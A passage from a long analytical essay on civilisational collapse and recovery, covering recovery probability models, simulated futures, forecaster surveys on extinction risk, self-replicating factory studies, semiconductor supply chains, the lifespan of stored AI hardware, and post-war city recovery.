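The commenter who raised the problem saw three possible outcomes. People might spread out and eventually be destroyed, stay close to home until they had learned to govern themselves, or put every colony under the watch of independent AI systems. The third would bring back the danger of tyranny that settlement was supposed to reduce. Space settlement is therefore a good defence against asteroids, but it is doubtful whether it would protect people from attackers.

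### Collapse, recovery and another time of perils

Thorstad's models treat every catastrophe as extinction. The calculators in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* instead allow civilisation to collapse and rebuild several times before it becomes safe or dies out.

These models divide history into stages. After a collapse, people may first struggle to survive, then live in a preindustrial society, and then industrialise again. Then they enter a new time of perils, in which they can build weapons capable of causing another collapse. If they get through it, they settle other planets and eventually other stars. The user gives a probability for each move between stages, including moves backwards and into extinction.

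A simplified version shows why recovery alone does not guarantee success. Suppose a civilisation in its time of perils has a 50 per cent chance of becoming safe, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 40 per cent chance of collapse. Let b be the chance that survivors of a collapse rebuild and face the same dangers again. The chance of eventually becoming safe is

0.5/(1 − 0.4b)

This comes to 78 per cent if b is 90 per cent, and 63 per cent if b is 50 per cent. Even if survivors always rebuild, it is only 83 per cent, because every new time of perils brings another 10 per cent chance of extinction.

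Later attempts may also be harder. The first industrial civilisation uses up the coal, oil and phosphorus that are easiest to reach. Its ruins would contain plenty of refined metal, but some of it would be too scattered or corroded to use. In a more detailed version of the model, the chance of success can therefore fall with each collapse. If it falls quickly, saving resources for later civilisations may be more useful than helping the first survivors rebuild faster. But survivors might instead become more cautious about dangerous technology, which could make the second attempt safer than the first.

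Smaller setbacks matter too, because they prolong the dangerous period. If the risk of a collapse is 0.2 per cent a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the chance that one happens before other planets are settled.

The model assumes, but does not establish, that a civilisation spread between stars would be safe, and it treats reaching that stage as the end of the danger. It also has little detail about AI or lasting dictatorship. It is mainly useful for getting people to state which step of recovery they doubt.

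### Ten simulated futures

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures for human civilisation over 1,000 years. They were partly interested in how long an alien civilisation would stay detectable, so they measured the share of time that a civilisation was active.

In each simulated year, technology grows by a fixed amount and people use up some of their resources. Civilisation collapses if the resources run out or if a random disaster strikes. It then keeps only a fraction of its technology and lies dormant for some decades before starting again with a fraction of its original resources. Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times with slightly different numbers. The table gives the starting assumptions for seven of these futures, with the result in the last column.

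| Future | Starting resources | Used each year | Technology kept | Years dormant | Resources restored | Yearly chance of disaster | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Out of Eden | 2,700 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 90% | 20 | 80% | 0.05% | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 50% | 70 | 35% | 0 | 91% |
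| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 60% | 70 | 35% | 0 | 87% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 30% | 60 | 20% | 0.1% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 20% | 100 | 10% | 0 | 38% |

The other three are Big Brother is Watching (a dictatorship short of resources), Wild West (a fragmented and competitive society) and Sword of Damocles (a high-tech society with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster every year). All three collapsed in every run, and Big Brother collapsed nearly ten times per run on average.

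Only two of the simulated futures, Golden Age and Out of Eden, never collapsed. Blanco and colleagues assumed that neither would have any net resource use or disasters, so nothing in the simulation could make them collapse. These futures illustrate invulnerability but are not evidence that anyone could achieve it. The researchers acknowledge that they also based the numbers for the other futures on stories about how different governments might behave.

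Blanco and colleagues then varied the assumptions one at a time. How fast people used resources and how much they got back after a collapse generally mattered most, but in Sword of Damocles the chance of disaster mattered more. The share of technology that survived a collapse had a negligible effect on every result, so the researchers left it out of the detailed comparison.

The model's equations guarantee this last finding, so it gives little reason to doubt that advanced tools would help survivors rebuild. Technology in the model does not make resources last longer, prevent disasters or shorten the dormant period. A civilisation that keeps 90 per cent of its technology therefore collapses and recovers on the same schedule as one that keeps 10 per cent. Blanco and colleagues recognise that real technology can open up new resources, for example through fusion power or asteroid mining, and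 suggest adding this link in future work.

The model can still show what would happen if technology made rebuilding faster. Living with the Land first collapses after 240 years, then is inactive for 100 years, active for 24, and collapses again. If it recovered in only five years, it would be active about 87 per cent of the time instead of 38 per cent. But it would also collapse about 27 times in 1,000 years instead of six or seven, because it would reach the next shortage sooner. To become resilient, it would also have to use fewer resources or reuse more of them.

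Every collapse in the simulation leads to a recovery, no matter how many came before, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate the chance of permanent destruction, which is what the invulnerability claim is about.

### What forecasters have said

The numbers in all these models are assumptions, so several groups have asked people for estimates. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked how likely it was that various disasters would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction was 19 per cent from all causes, including 5 per cent each from weapons made with molecular manufacturing and from superintelligent AI.

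That survey is mainly of historical interest. People who attend a conference on catastrophe probably worry about it more than most experts do, and the respondents did not have to defend their answers. Their concern about molecular weapons also reflects a debate that was much more active then than it is now.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over months or a few years. The other 80 were experts, many of them specialists in particular risks. All the participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in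 the world's population below 5,000. The table gives the participants' median forecasts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered germ | 0.01% | 1% |

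Both the specialists and the superforecasters thought a catastrophe much more likely than extinction, which fits the view that humanity is hard to wipe out. But months of argument barely narrowed their disagreement, and the specialists' estimate of the risk from engineered germs was 100 times the superforecasters'.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose dates had passed. One question was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. AI did so that July. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But neither group was clearly more accurate across all the short-term questions, so the results could not show which group was right about extinction.

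In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and others for the chance that this would happen within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent in both groups. The researchers may expect almost all the danger to come in the first century, as in a time of perils. They may also have paid little attention to the time limit, because each saw only one version of the question.

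A smaller study from the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024 brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. The groups were much closer on a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, to which the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance and the sceptics 30 per cent. So the sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100, which doesn't fit a short time of perils followed by safety.

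Metaculus, a public forecasting website, addresses recovery most directly. It has one question on whether humanity would recover if its population fell below 400 million, about 5 per cent of the present number, and another on how long recovery from a global catastrophe would take. Its forecasters are volunteers, so they are not a random sample of experts or of the public. They are also unlikely to learn whether they were right, because the first question can be scored only if the population falls that far, and the website would probably not survive such a collapse.

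None of these exercises covered the civilisation that Shulman describes. To test his claim, researchers would have to ask people to suppose that aligned AI, cheap local production and good protection against disease existed, and then to estimate the chance of permanent destruction in the following century. They would also have to ask separately about natural disasters, accidents and attacks, and about how quickly survivors with those tools could rebuild. Even then, respondents would find it hard to tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, and the invulnerability claim depends on that difference.

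## Engineering studies of self-sufficient production

Users of the calculators for collapse and recovery must estimate how likely survivors are to industrialise again. That likelihood depends partly on how small a group can be and still make everything that high technology needs. Engineers have studied this question mostly for factories on the Moon, which, like a town cut off by a catastrophe, could not order spare parts.

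### Machines that copy themselves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. The machine first follows its instructions to build a new body, then copies them, without interpreting them, into the new body's blank memory. Cells use their DNA in much the same way. This method avoids an old objection that a machine could not copy itself because its description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

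*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes von Neumann's simplest self-copying machine, which sits in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part and checks whether it is the one the instructions call for. If it is, the machine attaches it and looks for the next; if not, it throws the part back. Von Neumann also proved that a machine can copy itself in a more abstract model, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states.

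Von Neumann's proof answers the logical objection but leaves out most of the engineering. In *RepRap*, a paper about a printer that makes some of its own parts, Jones, Haufe and colleagues point out that he ignored fuel and energy. He also supplied his machine with finished parts, which makes copying much easier. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

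### A 100-ton seed

In 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers to the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. One team designed a factory that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and take a year to set up. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate out the useful elements, and other machines would cast parts and assemble them. A roof of solar panels would supply about 1.7 megawatts. The seed would then make 100 tons of components a year, enough for one copy.

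If every seed built one copy a year, there would be 512 seeds after ten years, counting the year of unpacking. If each finished machine immediately helped to build the next, the number would grow about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling, and there would be more than 12,000.

The team chose 100 tons and one year as trial values. Freitas and Zachary (1981) write that 100 tons was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and that it lay between earlier estimates for similar factories. Some equipment could not shrink much further, since the smallest practical chemical plant of the chosen type weighed about a tonne. Freitas and Zachary called their component figures "only crude estimates". Nobody showed that 100 tons was the smallest possible mass for the factory, and Freitas and Gilbreath write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

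The team divided closure into three kinds. Matter closure means that a factory can obtain every material and make every part it contains. Energy closure means that it can power its own work, and information closure means that it can control that work without outside help. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team aimed for complete matter and energy closure but not necessarily complete information closure, because people on Earth could direct the machines by radio.

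To get all its materials from lunar soil, the factory had to use few elements and avoid rare ones. The table compares its needs with two estimates of what the American economy used around 1970.

| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Tonnes of lunar soil per tonne of product |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 |
| American use of non-fuel resources, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 |
| American industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 |

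For all three mixes, 2 to 14 tonnes of soil would supply more than 90 per cent of the materials. Almost all the remaining digging would be for the last few per cent. Survivors on Earth would have better ores and plenty of scrap, and they could also save much work by designing machines that needed fewer elements.

The team argued that the factory could make the common types of part, including bolts, springs and pipes, with a few methods such as casting and laser cutting. It did not prove that the factory could make all its own parts. That would have required a list of every part and a way to make each one, which the team thought would probably take tens of thousands of hours of work. The factory would also have to make enough of each part quickly enough.

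The difficulty is that a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires on average r new kinds to make it. The full list will then contain

1,000/(1 − r)

kinds. If r is 0.5, the list stops at 2,000. If r is 0.9, it reaches 10,000, and if r is 1 or more, it never ends. The world economy shows that the list does end, since people already make all their machines with other machines. But nobody knows how short it could be.

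Information is now the easiest of the three to store. The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

### What a stock of missing parts can support

Several studies from around 1980 concluded that space factories could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. The rest would include electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers sometimes call the parts that a factory cannot make "vitamin parts", because it needs them only in small amounts.

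Suppose a factory can make a share c of its own mass, and the rest has to come from a stock S that nobody can replace. The stock will support a total mass of

S/(1 − c)

The second column of the table applies this to a stock of 10 tonnes. The third shows how long the same stock would last if the factory stayed at 100 tonnes and all its parts wore out every ten years.

| Closure | Total mass that 10 tonnes can support | Life of a 100-tonne factory |
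|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tonnes | 10 years |
| 96% | 250 tonnes | 25 years |
| 99% | 1,000 tonnes | 100 years |
| 99.9% | 10,000 tonnes | 1,000 years |

Raising closure from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore helps as much as having ten times the stock. Growth uses up the stock quickly. At 99.9 per cent closure, a factory that doubled in size every year would grow from 100 to 10,000 tonnes in less than seven years, and would then have no vitamin parts left for repairs.

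The formula also treats all missing parts as interchangeable, but the scarcest one limits production. The National Space Society published a design for a space factory that would use 150,000 tons of materials, of which 4,900 tons, about 3 per cent, would come from Earth. Only 21 tons of that would be dopants, the traces of other elements that turn pure silicon into a working electronic material. A factory that lacked only dopants would have a closure of 99.986 per cent by mass but could not make silicon solar cells.

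### Starting with crude machines

A group can start with simple machines instead of a complete factory. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) recommends this approach, called "bootstrapping", in which the machines make better ones and the industry grows from local materials. Philip Metzger and colleagues modelled this for the Moon in 2013. In their model, as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, grows into 156 tonnes of industry with 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed and faster manufacturing, the total could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

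The imported equipment makes up about 8 per cent of the smaller industry and 0.1 per cent of the larger one. The model's assumed closure therefore averages roughly 92 and 99.9 per cent, close to the values in the first and last rows of the table. Closure starts low and rises as the industry becomes able to produce items that are harder to make.

During those 20 years, operators on Earth control the machines remotely and keep sending equipment. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such help, but they would have air, water, manual labour and ruins full of useful metal, which the Moon lacks. Crude machines supplemented with salvaged materials are therefore a more realistic model for them than a sealed factory that makes everything from soil.

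The best-known attempt to build a self-copying machine is RepRap, a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, used one to print a set of its own plastic parts and assembled them into a working copy. The copy then printed one of its own parts. The printer could make 48 per cent of its parts by number, a share that would be lower if nuts and bolts were counted.

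Sells thought this share could rise to 67 per cent with a better design, and to 94 per cent if the printer could also use resin, flexible plastic and a conductive metal alloy. He did not expect the printer to make its own motors, heating element or some of its electronics until the far future. It also needed plastic, electricity and a person to assemble it.

Jones and colleagues designed the printer around this dependence. They compared it to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. Similarly, people would assemble new printers because the printers could also make things they wanted. They chose parts that anyone could buy cheaply around the world, and in the published version of *RepRap* they estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. The cheap parts made the printer spread quickly but also made it depend on world trade. After a collapse,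 it could make pipe fittings and tool handles from stored plastic until a motor failed.

### Building with molecules

Molecular manufacturing could in theory remove the need for vitamin parts, because one process would make the motors, frame and computers from a few simple chemicals. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a desktop factory in which tiny machines, working in a vacuum, press reactive molecules against chosen points on a workpiece, where they bond. Larger machines then join the pieces until the product is big enough to hold. He calculated that such a factory could make its own weight in products in about an hour.

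Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that machines like this were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so he thought a machine would need many "fingers" to control them, and there would not be room for all the fingers. He also thought the fingers would stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in cells by guiding reactions without gripping every atom.

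In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley argued that the molecular machines in cells work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would use neither water nor enzymes, because they would hold molecules in position mechanically.

Smalley's argument about fingers was weak because it was about something Drexler had not proposed. His point about materials was stronger. Bacteria are very small systems that copy themselves from simple food, but nobody has shown that a molecular machine can do the same with the hard materials of industry.

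Speed is another obstacle. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues took an hour and a half to write the letters "Si" in 12 silicon atoms with the tip of a microscope. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10^22 atoms, so even a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need nearly 700 million years to assemble a gram. A useful factory would need an enormous number of such machines working together, and they would have to build one another with very few mistakes.

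In 2006 the American National Academies reviewed for Congress whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Their committee did not rule it out, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the machines could carry out, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. It wanted further funding to go to researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

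People can now place atoms with great precision for a few purposes. In December 2025, a team from the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described an 11-qubit quantum processor in *Nature*. Its engineers use a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, let phosphorus atoms attach in the gaps, and bury them under more silicon. This adds a handful of phosphorus atoms to a crystal made by other equipment. By October 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a machine that could build varied solid objects molecule by molecule, let alone a copy of itself, so survivors of a catastrophe in the near future could not count on having one.

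### Why chips are the hardest part

With ordinary manufacturing, advanced computer chips are the hardest thing to replace. Production starts with quartz, which furnaces turn into silicon about 99 per cent pure. Chemical plants then purify the silicon until it contains less than one foreign atom in a billion. Other factories melt it, pull out a single large crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. A chip factory then builds circuits on each wafer layer by layer, which can take three months and more than 1,000 steps.

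The smallest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints them with light that air and glass absorb. The whole process therefore takes place in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Other stages also depend on very few suppliers:

| Stage | Main suppliers |
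|---|---|
| Purest quartz for crucibles | Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, with about half the market |
| Light-sensitive coatings for EUV | A few companies, mostly Japanese |
| EUV machines | ASML |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss in Germany |
| Most advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel behind it |

An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and uses about a megawatt of electricity, so it would outweigh NASA's entire seed and use more than half of the seed's power supply. Freitas and Gilbreath allowed 7 tonnes and perhaps 20 kilowatts for all the seed's chip-making equipment, which was meant for the much simpler chips of 1980.

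Even a very large country finds this chain hard to reproduce. China, with 1.4 billion people and a huge electronics industry, has spent years trying to replace the EUV machines it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. China is trying to match the world's best chips, which survivors would not need to do, but its difficulties suggest that a town or small country could not make such chips with present methods.

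Simple chips are much easier to make. In 2021 an American hobbyist, Sam Zeloof, made one with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage, although he started with ready-made wafers. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors, and chips like that would be enough to control a pump or a machine tool. But Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion.

People ran power stations, railways and hospitals before chips existed, so a society could recover most of its essential functions without them. The chip shortage matters more for invulnerability than for recovery, because several of the proposed defences depend on advanced AI.

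### How long a stored AI would last

An AI system that worked without the internet could help survivors diagnose a broken generator from a photograph, adapt a fertiliser recipe to the chemicals in a warehouse, or learn to make bearings. The files for a capable model fit on a single drive, and people can copy them freely. But the computers that run it would gradually fail, and the survivors could not make new ones.

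When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 AI chips in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9 faults per 100 chips each year, though some of the faulty chips probably worked again after a restart. The table shows how long a stock of computers would take to shrink to one working machine at different failure rates, assuming that stored machines fail as often as those in use.

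| Computers at the start | 5% fail each year | 10% fail each year | 20% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 years | 22 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 90 years | 44 years | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 135 years | 66 years | 31 years |
| 10,000 | 180 years | 87 years | 41 years |

If 10 per cent of computers fail each year, a stock ten times as large lasts only 22 years longer. Careful storage helps more, since halving the failure rate roughly doubles how long the stock lasts. Survivors could also repair some machines with parts from others. But old computers tend to fail faster, and those of the same age and design may wear out together. Flash drives can lose data after a few years without power, so someone would have to copy the files regularly.

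Power is a smaller problem. A workstation that uses 500 watts day and night needs 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which about eight ordinary solar panels could supply in a fairly sunny place. Panels lose only about half a per cent of their output each year. The batteries would probably need replacing after 10 or 15 years, but the survivors could do without them by running the computer only in daylight, or by building a small water turbine from copper wire and scrap steel. A diesel generator would burn about 1,300 litres a year, and untreated diesel often spoils within a year or two. During a nuclear winter, when people would most need advice, the panels would produce much less power.

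A stock of computers in good condition might therefore last for several decades. The first commercial microprocessor came in 1971, 24 years after the first transistor in 1947, and the H100 came 51 years after that. If survivors repeated this progress at the original pace, they would need to start with about 2,700 computers to expect one to still be working after 75 years. A ruined city would contain far more than that, though most would be too weak to run the best models.

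The survivors might redevelop technology faster than it was first developed because they would know which methods work, but they would also have far fewer people and factories. The AI might not know the unwritten skills that workers learn on the job. The survivors would be sensible to spend the first years printing its most useful instructions and training people, since printed instructions can be read without working computer chips.

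### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to make industry grow so fast that shortages like these would soon disappear. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of this growth in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call "a rough research note". In the first, AI directs human workers. They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, with more productive workers doubling it, better-run organisations tripling it, and more people in manual jobs doubling it again. In the second stage, robots build factories that make more robots. In the third, nanotechnology takes over, and the amount of physical labour could double within days.

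The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that the human economy doubled about once every thousand years during the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, a more cautious figure than doubling within days. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, explains that the estimate comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables suggest how quickly industries could build more of themselves if labour were free. Binder believes that annual doubling is possible even with heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials would not stop it.

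Robots are still far from building an economy by themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, annual output would reach 16 million in five years. But the estimate assumes people still run the factories and humanoids have not yet begun to speed up their own production.

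In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expected the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. One commenter thought that a superintelligent AI might learn more from each round of production, so growth would speed up sooner. Another argued that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as the piece suggested, because making the panels takes energy.

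The second objection can be quantified. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, which is a reasonable figure for present technology, a factory that used all its power to make more panels would need more than eight months to double its power supply. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. At that rate, each panel would have to generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Better panels or nuclear power could allow faster doubling, but nobody has shown that they could make weekly doubling possible.

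### Fast growth and small groups

Even if a large economy could double every year, a small group might not be able to grow at all. Binder's data cover the whole United States, which still buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands and many of its best chips from Taiwan. A town with a ten-thousandth of the American economy would still need a whole working chip factory to make its own chips.

Suppose advanced industry needs 200 kinds of plant, and the smallest workable plant of each kind weighs 500 tonnes. The smallest complete industry would then weigh 100,000 tonnes. A region that still had all 200 kinds could double its industry every year, making it about 1,000 times larger in a decade. A town with 100 tonnes of equipment could not start doubling yet. It would first have to build the missing plants one at a time, while its stock of vitamin parts ran down.

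If the industrial explosion is possible, it gives good reason to expect a fast recovery in a large country whose industry mostly survives a war, but much less reason to expect one among a few thousand survivors. For them, smaller plants would matter more than faster ones. If AI could redesign each of the 200 plants to weigh 5 tonnes instead of 500, a complete industry would weigh only 1,000 tonnes.

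A fast-growing economy may have little reason to develop small, self-sufficient plants. Large, specialised factories are usually cheaper to run, and a company trying to double its robots every year would probably buy its chips from the cheapest supplier. Growth could then make every region richer but more dependent on the others. Somebody would have to pay for the small plants as insurance and keep them working through the years when they were not needed.

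## What past disasters and recoveries show

Past storms, wars, plagues and the fall of whole societies give some idea of how well technology protects people and how quickly they recover. However, nobody has yet had to rebuild an industrial economy from a few small, self-sufficient plants.

### Fewer deaths from natural disasters

In 1970 a cyclone killed more than 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2020 Cyclone Amphan, one of the strongest storms on record in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 people there. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters, but investment is needed* (2024) uses these storms to illustrate a long fall in deaths from natural disasters. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because Amphan came ashore in India, just west of Bangladesh. Progress was also uneven. Storms in Bangladesh killed 15,000 people in 1985 and 140,000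 in 1991.

The global trend is similar, though less dramatic. The World Meteorological Organization found that deaths from weather and climate disasters fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019. The world's population roughly doubled in that time, so the average person's risk fell nearly sixfold.

Our World in Data attributes the fall in disaster deaths mainly to lower vulnerability. Forecasters give earlier warnings, farms produce more food, and more people live in solid buildings and can afford to replace what they lose. Famines have also become rare in well-functioning democracies. Hazards have not weakened, and climate change has probably made some of them worse. The population has quadrupled in a century, and many people live on exposed coasts. Old records leave out many small disasters, so the true fall may be larger than the data suggest.

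This is good evidence for Shulman's view that wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters. But all these disasters left most of the world unharmed. After a cyclone, satellites still work and other regions can send food and doctors.

### How bombed cities came back

In 1945 American bombers burned much of urban Japan. One raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March killed at least 80,000 people. By the end of the war, the typical targeted city had lost half its built-up area.

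In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Davis and Weinstein studied how 303 Japanese cities grew after the bombing of the Second World War. They compared each city's change in population share between 1940 and 1947 with its change between 1947 and 1960. Other things also affected cities during the war, so they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the effect of the bombing. An estimate of 0 would mean the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean cities had fully recovered.

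The estimate of how far cities recovered was −1.05, where −1 means a full recovery. After allowing for how fast each city had grown before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. So the typical city regained its pre-war size relative to other cities within 15 to 20 years. Even Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the residents, returned to its pre-war trend.

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years of the atomic bombing. They attribute this to the benefits people and businesses get from being near one another. But in their model the city centre could also have failed to recover, so recovery depended on more than physical rebuilding.

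These cities also had a largely intact country around them. About 80 per cent of the cities in the study, with 37 per cent of the urban population, escaped almost untouched. In cities where bombing killed anyone, it killed an average of 1 per cent of residents, so most of the missing residents were refugees who could come home. The cities could buy food and materials from undamaged regions, and Japan received American food aid. Government rebuilding money made little difference. In the four worst-hit cities, where populations grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960, it accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

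Davis and Weinstein compared cities with one another, so their result does not show that Japan as a whole recovered. A bombed city could regain its old share of the population even if the country stayed poor.

*Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a blog article on later research, reports that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not. The two halves of Germany had similar technology but very different economic systems, so technology alone does not explain recovery.

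### When a disaster breaks a society

Economists usually study shocks from which recovery is possible, such as recessions, floods and wars, according to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Hanson (2007) considers much worse shocks in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. He argues that machines, skills and institutions are valuable mainly in combination. A nuclear engineer may earn millions in a rich country but have no use for her skills in a poor one. A long failure of electricity, water or transport could therefore stop much of the rest of the economy.

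Cooperation might break down too. People often keep their promises because a bad reputation would hurt them later, but in a severe crisis they care less about the future. Hanson imagines a judge who would never normally take a bribe but might take one to save his life. Thieves would then expect to escape punishment, and other people would stop investing in anything thieves could take.

Hanson does not say how severe a crisis would have to be for this to happen. One expert told Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether humanity could survive a collapse, that the economy might fail if 40 per cent of people had died or stopped working, but she could not find a written source for this. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after disasters, but Rodriguez notes that people in disasters can usually expect outside help. Survivors of a worldwide collapse could not, so she expects them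 to fight over food until there is enough for everyone still alive.

Hanson also considers how common very large disasters are. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that severity S exceeds some level s in a given period is roughly

P(S > s) = ks^(−α)

where k and α are constants. A smaller α means that large disasters are more common relative to small ones. The table uses the values he collected for deaths.

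| Kind of disaster | α | Frequency of a death toll ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes and terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 4% as often |
| Floods | 1.35 | 4% as often |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 26% as often |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 39% as often |
| Measles and whooping cough | 0.26 | 55% as often |

When disasters that kill ten times as many people happen more than a tenth as often, the largest ones account for most of the expected deaths. If wars follow this pattern, a war that kills more people than all earlier ones combined could come after several peaceful decades, so a long fall in average deaths would give little reassurance.

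The pattern may not hold for disasters larger than any on record, and Hanson acknowledges that researchers dispute it. It is especially doubtful for earthquakes, because each one shakes only part of the world, while wars and plagues can spread much further.

The risk of extinction also depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, a disaster strong enough to kill most people would usually kill them all. Hanson calculates that the figures for war would then imply roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. But some people live in remote places or have large stores of food. He represents these differences with

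1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the total population and D is the number who die. When S equals T, half of the population dies, and when S is 99 times T, 1 per cent survives. The chance that fewer than 100 people survive is then about 1 in 500,000 a year, or 1 in 5,000 per century. This is still 200 times the risk that Shulman expects in a mature civilisation. Hanson describes his own analysis as very crude, and the huge gap between his two results shows how much depends on the assumption about vulnerability.

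### Refuges for a hundred people

Hanson assumes that 100 people living near one another could restart humanity. Groups of about 70 seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. He thinks that once the survivors could farm and share ideas as early farmers did, humanity would return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years.

At the farming era's pace of one doubling every thousand years, 100 people would need about 23,000 years, close to his estimate, to reach the roughly 700 million alive in 1750. A population that grew by 1 per cent a year would need only about 1,600 years, but it would have to expand its farms and skills just as quickly. If the survivors could not farm, recovery might take far longer than 20,000 years, because hunter-gatherer populations took about 250,000 years to double.

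Hanson suggests building refuges, such as secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine, to improve the chance that enough people survive. The occupants would need a way to watch the surface and keep out desperate people who might take their supplies. A sperm bank could provide genetic variety if only a few people survived. In his example, halving the number of survivors needed would cut the yearly risk of extinction by about a quarter.

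He doubts that advanced machines would be much use in a refuge, because they would soon break. Books might describe methods that 100 people could not carry out. He would prefer to shelter real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, with the tools they already use, and rotate them to keep their skills fresh. He also suggests testing refuges by leaving volunteers nearby to see whether they can live simply for long periods.

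Hanson thinks it matters little on a cosmic scale whether recovery takes 1,000 years or 100,000. Shulman hopes that industry would regrow much faster. The kind of refuge Hanson describes could save the species but leave it without industry for thousands of years.

### Surviving without industry

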